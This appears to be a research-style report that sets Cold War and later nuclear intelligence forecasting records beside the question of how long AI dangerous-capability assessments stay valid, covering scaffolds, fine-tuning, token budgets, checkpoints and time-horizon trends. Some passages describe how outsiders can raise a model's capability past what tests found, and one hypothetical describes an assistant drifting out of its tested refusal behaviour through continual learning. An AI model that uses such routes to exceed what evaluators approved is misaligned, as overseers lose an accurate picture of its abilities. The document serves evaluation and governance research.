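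By 1969 British ministers were asking analysts a different question, whether they would have notice of an Indian nuclear test. The committee thought it unlikely that India had decided on a weapons program or would start one in the next five years, barring large-scale Chinese hostility. It promised "six months' warning of an atmospheric test" and longer warning of a full-scale underground one. But if India wanted only to demonstrate that it could set off a device, the committee said, it could do so at short notice and could probably conceal the preparations for some time.

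India did almost exactly that when it exploded a single device underground and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion, the term for blasts meant for uses such as excavation. Britain did not give six months' warning, but Bollfrass says that the test arguably fell under the exception. A minister who remembered only the promise would have been badly misled. Another British report from early 1969 predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability over the next five years. The test came after five years and four months, so the forecast was literally correct but of no help to anyone in 1974.

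American, British and West German analysts misjudged India mainly because they all assumed that it would not put safeguarded foreign equipment to explosive use. Gaps in their knowledge of India's reactors mattered less, since India hid very little and its plutonium was no secret. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied on condition of peaceful use, but Indian officials had openly said that an underground peaceful explosion would break neither their supply agreements nor the treaty that limited nuclear tests. British analysts once wrote that India might evade safeguards at the Canadian reactors, but they cut the sentence before sending the assessment to their allies.

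Analysts also wrongly expected India to decide to test in response to some move by China or Pakistan, and they saw no such move. In its review afterward, the US intelligence community found that production analysts had paid "scant attention" to the few reports that pointed to a test, and that collectors had each assumed someone else was responsible for finding hard evidence.

Some of the longer-range judgments were good. In August 1972 American analysts saw a roughly even chance that India would test a nuclear device within several years and call the test peaceful. In December 1973, five months before the explosion, the British committee wrote that India might develop nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes. Neither gave a date that would have helped a government act. After the test, the Americans judged that India was more likely than not to build nuclear weapons, but India did not decide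 on an arsenal until 1989.

### North Korea's missiles

When Donald Trump took office in January 2017, intelligence agencies told his administration it had upward of four years to slow or stop the development of a North Korean missile that could carry a nuclear warhead to an American city. One official who took part in the early reviews recalled a date of 2020, perhaps 2022. These figures come from WRAL's *U.S. Intelligence Failed to Foresee North Korea’s Nuclear Strides*, a *New York Times* report from early 2018 that relies heavily on unnamed officials.

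The advice was reasonable given the visible evidence. Seven of the eight intermediate-range missiles North Korea tested in 2016 had failed. But its leader, Kim Jong Un, had stopped those tests in October 2016 and switched to a different engine, based on an old Soviet design and apparently developed in parallel. In May 2017 North Korea flew a missile that could reach the American territory of Guam. On 4 July it tested its first intercontinental missile. In September it set off its sixth nuclear device, which was about 15 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and probably a hydrogen bomb. Officials had been told that a North Korean hydrogen bomb was still years away. The missile it tested in November could fly about 8,100 miles, far enough to reach anywhere in the United States.

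Senior intelligence officials admitted to two false assumptions. They had assumed that North Korea would need about as long to master rocketry as other countries did during the Cold War, and so underestimated its access to computer modeling and foreign expertise. They had also misjudged how much priority Kim gave the program. The first mistake resembles the use of the American timetable in 1947. Rocket designs were much easier to move than a uranium plant, and one official said they would fit on a thumb drive.

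The older assumption that weapons programs move slowly has some support. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery holds that every other country has taken longer to build nuclear weapons than the Manhattan Project did, because nuclear knowledge and equipment are hard to transfer from one place to another, according to the Wilson Center's *Alexander H. Montgomery*. North Korea's program as a whole fits this pattern, since American satellites spotted signs of its plutonium reactor in the early 1980s and the country first tested a bomb in 2006. But an analyst who relied on the slow average would have missed the sudden improvement in its missiles in 2017.

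Earlier forecasts about North Korea were more accurate than later ones. In 2000 the National Intelligence Council, which produces American intelligence estimates, predicted that North Korea would "most likely" have a nuclear missile able to hit American cities by 2015. In 2011 Defense Secretary Robert Gates said that North Korea was within five years of being able to fire a long-range missile. Both dates were a little early. The sense of urgency faded as North Korean rockets failed in public, and by 2017 the agencies were predicting a date several years too late. As with the Soviet bomb, their estimates had become less accurate even though they had gathered more information.

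A spokesman for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence disputed this account, saying that North Korea's capabilities fell within the "projection windows" of recent assessments and that the agencies had not been surprised. The dispute is partly about what counts as a weapon. A missile that can fly 8,100 miles is not yet a weapon if its warhead burns up on re-entry, and when the report appeared, North Korea had not shown that a warhead could survive. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought that North Korea needed at least two more years and several more tests. If the agencies' 2020 date referred to a proven warhead on a proven missile, the events of 2017 alone did not refute it. Good Authority draws a similar distinction, crediting American intelligence with decades of sound strategic warning while conceding that it missed particular tests.

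### Iraq, 2002

The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq was wrong in the other direction. Most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had begun to rebuild its nuclear program at about the time UN inspectors left in December 1998. They thought Iraq could probably make a weapon between 2007 and 2009 if it produced its own fissile material, or within a year if it obtained the material abroad.

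The Iraq Survey Group searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion. Its final report, issued under Charles Duelfer in September 2004, concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its ability to produce nuclear weapons after 1991, so the agencies had estimated a timeline for a program that was not under way.

Two further inquiries, by the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2004 and a presidential commission in 2005, examined how this happened. The agencies had relied heavily on UN inspectors for information, and the Senate committee found that after the inspectors left in 1998, the agencies had no human source of their own inside Iraq reporting on weapons programs. Analysts knew that Iraq had run a large secret program in the 1980s and lied about it, and that American analysts had underestimated it before the 1991 war. With little new information to correct this picture, they kept relying on it to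 interpret ambiguous evidence.

The best-known example is a set of aluminum tubes that Iraq tried to buy in 2001. CIA analysts took them for centrifuge parts. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were more likely for artillery rockets, and the specialists were right. The agencies did have some new evidence in 2002, but people who already believed the nuclear program existed saw it as proof.

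The inspectors' departure should have made analysts less certain in both directions, as it has in Iran since June 2025. Instead, many treated the lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding things well. Bollfrass notes that Iraq's government encouraged this mistake by deliberately keeping others guessing about its weapons to deter Iran. He also quotes the view that American intelligence could not or would not grasp that the earlier inspections had succeeded. By 2002 the 1998 picture was old, and it had already been wrong on the central question when the inspectors left.

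### Counting the whole record

Four famous failures are weak evidence of how often the agencies were right. In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, a once-secret CIA article, Smith wrote that audiences always asked him about the estimators' track record and that his answer was usually "vague and unconvincing". Scholars have since tried to work out that record from declassified papers.

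Miller (2021) made the most transparent attempt to measure this accuracy in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, using judgments from US estimates issued between 1957 and 1966. Each judgment was about a country's current or future nuclear intentions, and most covered the next ten years. According to Miller's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*, he scored 199 judgments and excluded another 54 because they used words such as "could" or "might", which no outcome can contradict. He counted a judgment as correct if analysts gave an event a better than even chance and it happened, or a worse than even chance and it didn't. Close to 80 percent were correct.

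Analysts' accuracy rose sharply, from 39 percent in 1957 to 56 percent in 1958 and 92 percent in 1960, and stayed above 80 percent after that. In the first two years, they said 14 times that they were virtually certain a country wanted or would want the bomb, and they were right six times. From 1960 to 1966, they made 31 such judgments and were right 29 times.

Miller also used the Brier score, the average of (p − o)² over all forecasts, where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers "50 percent" scores 0.25. For the countries that the agencies had singled out as targets in 1958, the analysts of 1957 and 1958 scored 0.520. They would have scored 0.243 if they had used the average rate for every country. From 1960 to 1966, analysts scored 0.065, against 0.230 for the average rate.

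Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early failures. Better satellites don't explain it well, because the first American spy satellites concentrated on countries other than the allies whose assessments had improved. President Kennedy's interest in the subject doesn't explain it well either, because he took office in 1961 and accuracy had already risen by 1960. Analysts also began to predict "no" far more often, which is usually correct for nuclear weapons, but their "yes" predictions improved as well, from 44 to 84 percent correct. The sample is effectively somewhat smaller than it sounds, because it includes repeated judgments about the same countries. It contains 20 each about West Germany and Japan, and an analyst who understood Japan in 1960 would probably be right about it again in 1961.

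Other scholars looked at different material and reached less cheerful or contrary results.

| Study | What the authors scored | Cases | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | whether a state wanted the bomb or would come to want it | 199 US judgments, 1957–66 | close to 80% right |
| Bollfrass | intentions and capabilities | US, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina, 1960s–80s | capabilities usually right, clear overestimates a minority |
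| Good Authority | estimates of nuclear programs | US, British and German agencies in the Cold War | US and British over 90% right, and far more underestimates than overestimates |
| Montgomery and Mount | how far weapons programs had progressed | US estimates of 16 states | overestimates the most common result |

Bollfrass also wrote the Good Authority article, in which he reports that British and American estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, while half of those by continental European agencies were wrong. By his count, underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. He does not say how many estimates he reviewed or how he scored them, so these figures deserve less weight than Miller's. Agencies did better where the IAEA's inspections were stricter, and worse on large programs and on those that imported much of their equipment.

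Montgomery and Mount's *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on 16 of the 25 states thought to have attempted a nuclear weapon, found that the United States overestimated programs much more often than it underestimated them or got them right. Montgomery and Mount mainly blamed the influence of policy. Koch's *Weapons grade*, a 2010 profile of Montgomery, counts nine overestimated programs among the 16 states, including those of Libya, Iran and North Korea.

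### Why the counts disagree

Some of the disagreement disappears when estimates of whether a state wanted a bomb are scored separately from estimates of whether it could build one. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Argentina secretly built a uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. British assessments overlooked the plant, and American ones did not mention it, although the CIA later claimed to have known about it since 1981. Yet analysts in both countries doubted that Argentina was pursuing a weapon, and they were probably right. Scholars could therefore count the case as a success if they scored intentions, or as an underestimate if they scored capabilities. In 1965, the British correctly judged that India had not decided to build a bomb, but they overestimated how fast it could build one.

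According to Bollfrass, earlier research by Jonas Schneider and others shows that American forecasts of nuclear proliferation tended to be overestimates, with some underestimates. In the 1950s, American analysts saw France, China, West Germany, Japan, Sweden and Israel among the countries with the greatest potential to develop nuclear weapons (National Security Archive, 2005). All six had the means or could acquire them, but only three went on to build a bomb. Laboratories and reactors are easier to observe than intentions, so an analyst who relies on them will tend to predict too many nuclear states.

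The balance of errors also depends on the period studied. In Miller's figures, 18 of the 22 errors in 1957 and 1958 were false alarms about states that did not seek the bomb, but 13 of the 21 errors from 1960 to 1966 concerned states that analysts had wrongly expected to abstain. A scholar who starts in the 1950s will therefore find more overprediction than one who starts in the 1960s, as Bollfrass does in his ten-to-one comparison.

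That leaves a conflict between Bollfrass's tally and Montgomery and Mount's, because both include judgments of how far programs had progressed. Their different units may explain part of it. Montgomery and Mount classify whole countries, so one period of exaggeration can determine a country's classification, while Bollfrass counts individual estimates, most of which were unremarkable and correct. Later evidence can also change the scoring. In 2010 Montgomery thought the American claim that North Korea had a developed uranium enrichment program looked dubious, and he listed the country among the overestimates. That same year North Korea invited Hecker to see a complete enrichment plant that it had installed undetected at a site under regular satellite surveillance.

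Underestimates of a weapons program's progress are also easier to notice than overestimates. When a state tests a bomb years ahead of the forecast, everyone learns of the mistake that day. If analysts say a state is three years from a bomb and it is really ten years away, the error stays hidden unless the state opens its files or another army occupies it, as in Iraq. The famous cases therefore make the agencies look more complacent than they were.

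None of these studies directly measures how many months or years a typical time-to-weapon estimate was off. This would be hard to measure because most estimates count from a decision to build, and many states never decided to build. The closest figure is in Miller's appendix, where he compared judgments that used the standard ten-year window with those that gave a more specific time frame. After he controlled for the type of country and the period, the more specific judgments were about 34 percentage points less likely to be correct. The estimates a government could most easily plan around were therefore also the most likely to be wrong. This doesn't show that the analysts who gave them were worse at their work, since a narrower window is harder to hit.

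## What changes an AI system's capabilities after it has been assessed?

An AI system can become more capable after a test if its developer changes the model or someone finds a better way to use it. Only a few companies can train a new frontier model, but many people can improve the system around one, often cheaply and without telling anyone. The table gives rough figures for the six sources of change that matter most today.

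| Source of change | Who can cause it | Cost | Time needed | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | a few well-funded developers | tens of millions of dollars or more | months | everyone, once it is on sale |
| New checkpoint under the same name | the developer | part of normal development | weeks | often only the developer |
| Fine-tuning | the developer, some customers, anyone with the weights | usually under 1% of the original training | days to weeks | the developer, if it provides the service |
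| Better scaffold or tools | anyone who can program | staff time and trial runs | weeks to build, minutes to copy | the public, if somebody publishes it |
| More inference-time compute | anyone who can pay | tens of dollars a run in one study | none | the company that runs the model |
| Restricted data or equipment | governments and a few others | high to create, low to reuse | varies | almost nobody |

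### New models and new checkpoints

A new frontier model is the most expensive of these changes and the easiest to notice. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, used around $50 million of computing, according to an estimate quoted in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). Releasing a new model doesn't change the older ones, so it affects only judgments about AI in general.

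Testers sometimes carry a negative finding over from one model to the next. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had concluded that small further steps beyond OpenAI's GPT-5 were unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves. It judged a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to be a small step because nothing critical had changed in the model's design, training incentives or access. METR also estimated the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so a fairly large step could go undetected.

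Developers also keep training a model and release the result under the same name. A recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and gave only to selected partners. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on a simulated corporate network, with a 32-step task that AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model finished the task in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer checkpoint finished 6 of 10 runs on the same network and 3 of 10 on a second network that no model had completed before.

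With only ten runs, the difference could be due to chance. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of the nine successes nearly one time in five. The results on the second network make a real improvement more likely, because the earlier checkpoint had never finished it.

The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview was the version that Anthropic's partners had received on 7 April, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by a research group that tracks AI progress. AISI's first results came from an earlier, weaker checkpoint, so its later results don't show that the model improved after its release. The shared name contributed to a public argument over whether Mythos Preview was any better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also finished 3 of 10 runs on the first network. GPT-5.5 was about equal to the early checkpoint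 but weaker than the one that partners were using.

AISI could report the difference because it had access to both versions. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a model has changed since they last used it, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) notes that developers disclose little about how often they make updates.

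### Gains without a new model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that do not come from a better base model. They describe three kinds:

- Inference gain comes from spending more computing while the model works on a task.
- Systems gain comes from what people add for a particular use, such as scaffolds, tools, elaborate prompts and narrow fine-tuning.
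- Asset gain comes from combining the model with something its developer and testers did not have, such as classified data.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it fits a little awkwardly here, but Goemans and colleagues include it because a customer can do it without waiting for the developer's next model. Many systems combine more than one kind of gain. For example, a program that looks for software flaws may need special tools to read code and a large computing budget to follow up many leads.

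Goemans and colleagues think forecasting is most promising for inference gain, because researchers have begun to find regular relationships between computing and performance. Systems gain is harder to extrapolate, and even the present level of asset gain is hard to establish.

Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, and a developer has an interest in the view that others share responsibility for what its models can do. But much of the evidence for non-model gains comes from elsewhere, and some of it is several years old.

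### What fine-tuning costs

Davidson and colleagues tried in 2023 to put different improvements on a single scale, which they called the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose that developers train a model with an amount of computing C, and that somebody later adds an enhancement that improves its performance. Let C′ be the computing that would have trained an unenhanced model to the same improved level. The compute-equivalent gain is then

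CEG = C′ / C.

The figure for Toolformer comes from a comparison with GPT-3. Researchers fine-tuned a fairly small model to use a calculator, a search engine and several other tools, using about 0.1 percent as much computing as its original training. The model then beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, math and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to a more than 20-fold increase in training computing.

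Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. For GPT-4, that would have been less than $500,000, or less than $5,000 in the cheapest cases.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and were not highly confident in any single figure. Most of the gains are narrow. A model that has learned to use a calculator performs like a much larger one at arithmetic, but it may be no better at chemistry. The cost estimates matter more than the exact gains for judging hazards, because they imply that thousands of organizations could afford to fine-tune a model that only a handful could afford to train.

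Customers can fine-tune a closed model only if the developer offers that service, and the developer then controls the methods and can check the data customers submit. People who have a model's weights can fine-tune it in private and in any way they like.

### How much a better scaffold adds

In 2024 METR compared how much a developer's later training improved a model with how much outsiders could add. It used 195 fairly easy tasks, such as simple programming, repairing servers and answering questions with the help of the web. Before OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to follow instructions, the model solved 5 percent of them in a basic scaffold. The version OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30 percent in the same scaffold. METR then put considerable effort into better prompts and tools, and added a second model that chose the best of eight candidate actions at every step. This raised the success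 rate to 38 percent, but the 8-point gain was not statistically significant.

METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model much more capable once its developer has trained it competently for such work, but saw reasons for error in both directions. It had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so OpenAI's training may have made less difference than METR measured. It could also fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, and full access to the weights, which a thief would have had, might have produced substantially better results.

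Newer comparisons give mixed results on how much the scaffold matters. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five current models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of research tasks for AI assistants. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 28 percentage points between scaffolds, excluding runs spoiled by a software fault. With those runs counted as failures, the gap was 14 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and only 6 for GPT-5.5. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports differences between scaffolds of up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model, on a widely used programming test.

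Vats and Golev found smaller effects in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*. They ran two programming models in three scaffolds, and each model's success rate varied by no more than 8 points. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) addresses a common suspicion that METR's simple scaffolds understate models' abilities by comparing them with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. Neither product did significantly better. When METR resampled its data, Claude Code outperformed METR's scaffold with Claude Opus 4.5 about half the time, and Codex did so with GPT-5 about one time in seven.

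These results are compatible if two competent scaffolds usually perform about equally well and large gaps appear when one of them has a fault or lacks a tool the task needs. That would reassure testers who check their scaffolds carefully, although none of these experiments directly measured a dangerous capability.

The scaffold has a much larger effect on cost. Vats and Golev found that the number of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) used per solved task varied by up to 40 times. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed leaderboard results for 18 models and found cases where a different scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. They call their analysis a first pass, and the size of the saving depends on the one general-purpose scaffold they used as a baseline. Even so, a cheaper scaffold can affect a hazard judgment without raising the success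 rate, because an attacker with a small budget can afford many more attempts.

Once a good scaffold design is public, anyone can copy it. Goemans and colleagues contrast this with the weights of a closed model, which the developer can keep private. Attackers also have the skill to build scaffolds themselves. Goemans and colleagues cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex one around Claude Code in the fall of 2025.

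### One model with two scores

The largest recent gap in scores between scaffolds was for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC-AGI tests, tested the model on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize published two headline scores with different scaffolds on the same day, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

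The difference came almost entirely from the harness, or scaffold. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

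| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Raising the effort from low to maximum added 45 points in the standard harness and less than 1 point in the Provider Adapter. A tester's conclusion about how much extra thinking helps this model would therefore have depended on the harness. The run that scored 99.9 percent also cost less, at about $19,000, than the run that scored 62.7 percent, which cost $26,000.

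OpenAI had found the same effect in its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. With the official harness, the model had to work out each game again after every move. OpenAI was testing its own model and recommending its own software, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the finding.

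ARC Prize now reports both scores because the standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The two scores are easy to confuse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage set Astra's 99.9 percent beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness.

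### More computing while the model works

Testers usually limit how long a model may work on a task. Until recently the limit made little difference, because models got stuck early. In METR's 2024 experiments, for example, success rates had leveled off by 500,000 tokens.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved more hacking tasks when they could use more tokens. AISI and Irregular, a company that runs similar tests, gave models from before and during November 2025 much larger token budgets than usual. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and used a tool that condensed the history so that the models could keep track of it. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did.

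AISI also found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. If s is the success rate and B the budget in tokens, then roughly

s = a + b · log₂ B,

where a and b depend on the model and the tasks. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. Between those budgets there are about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds a little over 5 points. The next 5 points would need 100 million tokens, and the 5 after that would need 200 million.

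Even at the 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. An attacker who cares about a single target can easily afford that. Testers need to repeat many tasks several times to get a reliable estimate, so the same token limit costs them far more in total.

AISI notes that its samples were small and that it could not fully separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. The finding also may not hold outside hacking. When METR raised Claude Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from the usual 8 million tokens to 32 million, the model's time horizon in software engineering barely changed.

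AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens in its long-running series of cyber tests so that it can compare new models with old ones, and it says the results understate what the models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit, and it also solved the sixth on every attempt once the limit was removed.

Extra computing can also make up for a weaker model. Goemans and colleagues cite Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model that performed as well as larger models such as OpenAI's o3-mini once researchers applied a new inference method. Attackers who can do this have less need to get around a closed model's safeguards. They can also run the open model on their own hardware, where no company would notice unusually heavy use.

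### Restricted data and equipment

Asset gain is the least understood of the three kinds. Governments hold undisclosed software vulnerabilities, unpublished data on pathogens and specialized military hardware, and developers cannot test their models with these assets. Goemans and colleagues say the size of the effect is hard to assess but could be significant. They cite Davidson and colleagues, who they say estimated the effect of specialized data as equivalent to a thousandfold increase in training compute.

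That figure only weakly supports the claim. Davidson and colleagues did find a gain of more than 2,000 on two math tests, but that gain came from combining carefully cleaned science and math texts with a method that generates many answers and submits the most common one. The cleaned texts alone gave a gain of more than 67. None of this involved secret material, so it gives little idea of what a weapons laboratory could get from a model.

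Since few actors hold such assets, asset gain threatens findings about states much more than findings about novices.

### Missed in the test or added later

A system can score higher on a second test because the first test was faulty, even if the system has not improved. Epoch AI found that one company running an open-weight model did not receive the setting for reasoning effort, so the model scored the same at all three effort levels. Other companies cut off answers before the model had finished. Fixing such a fault raises the score, but the model is the same, and careful users could have had the better performance all along.

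AISI writes that elicitation can "unlock or enhance" a trained model's latent abilities, and it can be hard to tell which happened. Either way, a hazard judgment depends on whether the actor could have obtained the same performance on the date of the test.

By this standard, the official ARC-AGI-3 harness missed a capability of GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI was already using both settings in ChatGPT and Codex. A hacking test that stops at 10 million tokens also misses capability, since almost any attacker could pay for 50 million. But if researchers developed the method that improved Qwen3-4B only after the model's release, an earlier test could have been correct for the methods available at the time, and the capability came later.

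Whether a capability already existed at the time of the assessment or appeared later can also depend on who the attacker is. Gundlach and colleagues say that technical progress typically cuts the price of a given level of AI performance to about a tenth each year. If an attack needs $100,000 worth of computing, a state can afford it today, and a test that overlooks it has missed an existing capability. At that rate, the same attack would cost about $1,000 in two years, which is when a hobbyist would gain the capability. Goemans and colleagues report that developers increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could get from a model within a given time, rather than trying to find its absolute limit.

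More effort during testing can reveal only capabilities that already exist. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that developers might struggle to define the strongest attacker they need to match when attackers' methods keep improving. This is especially true of open-weight models, because the developer would have to match everything the whole research community might discover, which no test on the day of release can do.

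### Models that keep learning

Today's models do not learn from the people who use them. The developer trains a model, freezes its weights, tests it and then releases it. Some products appear to learn because they can look up earlier conversations, but they do this by adding old text to the model's input, which does not change the weights.

Under continual learning, a model's weights would change while people used it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical programming assistant that learns from its users' reactions. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it, so it becomes better at exploiting them. Users, most of them with legitimate reasons, object when it refuses requests, so it gradually learns to refuse less often. After six months, the original tests of its abilities and refusals no longer describe it, though nobody set out to change it. Repeating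 the tests might not solve this, because the model could also learn from them.

Goemans and colleagues list continual learning as a possible later source of change, along with robot bodies and the combined effects of very many interacting AI systems. A major technical obstacle to continual learning is that models tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks continual learning at scale is still fairly far off for frontier models.

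### How much still depends on the base model

Goemans and colleagues discuss an important objection to their own argument, which is that the base model limits how much scaffolds and extra computing can bring out. Many of the well-known successes used models at or near the frontier. One was Big Sleep, a Google system that gave a model tools for reading and debugging code and became the first AI agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. If the objection is right, testers can concentrate on new base models and worry less about what people build around them.

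Several of the results above support it. In 2024 and 2026, METR found little benefit from more elaborate scaffolds, and AISI found that newer models make better use of a large token budget. In the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, the score rose from 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra, a larger increase than Astra got from the better harness. Davidson and colleagues had already observed that many enhancements work only once the model is large enough.

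The same evidence also counts against relying on the base model alone. If stronger models gain more from extra computing, the gap between what a quick test finds and what a determined attacker can achieve may grow with each generation. Starace expected scaffolds to help stronger models less, reasoning that a capable model needs less help, but Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from the more structured scaffolds on the harder tasks. This was a single experiment with the models' reasoning mode switched off, so it isn't conclusive, but it suggests that testers should measure the effect of scaffolds again for each new model rather than assume that it has shrunk.

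Goemans and colleagues accept that base models matter, but answer the objection by asking who can reach a dangerous level of capability. Cheap improvements to ordinary models may let many more people do what once required the best systems, without advancing the frontier. The hazard from a well-funded state therefore depends mainly on the next frontier model, while an assessment of amateurs can become wrong within a month, even if no company releases anything, because somebody has published a better scaffold for a model that everyone already has.

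## How long does a finding that an AI system is not dangerous stay true?

Based on recent trends, a finding that no available AI system has a particular dangerous capability is likely to stay true for months rather than years. The exact time depends on how far the best system was from the danger threshold, how much capability the test missed, and how fast developers are improving their systems. A finding about one fixed model, by contrast, stays true until someone gets enough extra performance out of that model to reach the threshold, which may take a week or never happen.

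### The recent record

AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that AI models can complete. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need, then estimates the length at which a model would succeed 80 percent of the time. This cyber time horizon was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. By May, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had done substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

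The February estimate does not depend on any single model. When AISI left models out one at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The tasks are a weaker point. AISI timed human experts on a little over a third of them and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so these tasks can't show where it would start to fail.

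OpenAI's classification of its own models changed about as quickly. Its Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has a High level and a Critical level above it. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*). On 9 July, it gave three new models the same classification (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level.

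The move from High to Critical took just under seven months. OpenAI made the February classification as a precaution, without establishing that the model had reached High, so these dates show when the company made its decisions better than they show how fast the capability grew. The July classification may still be right for the GPT-5.6 models. But anyone who took it to mean that OpenAI had nothing at the Critical level could rely on it for less than eight weeks.

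### How METR measures the pace

METR's time horizons are the best-known public record of how fast AI systems are improving at long tasks. The tasks mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR explained in March 2026, it assumes that a system's chance of success, p, depends on the time t that a skilled human would need for the task:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

The 50 percent time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR gives each model several attempts at each of about 230 tasks and finds the h and β that best fit the results. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

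The first five values in this table come from METR's January 2026 version of the series, and the last comes from its March analysis.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (a later version) | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
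| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | — |

The doubling time depends heavily on the starting date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method and found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. METR's January figures were 196 days counting from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. AISI used METR's data at 80 percent reliability and got 4.2 months counting from late 2024.

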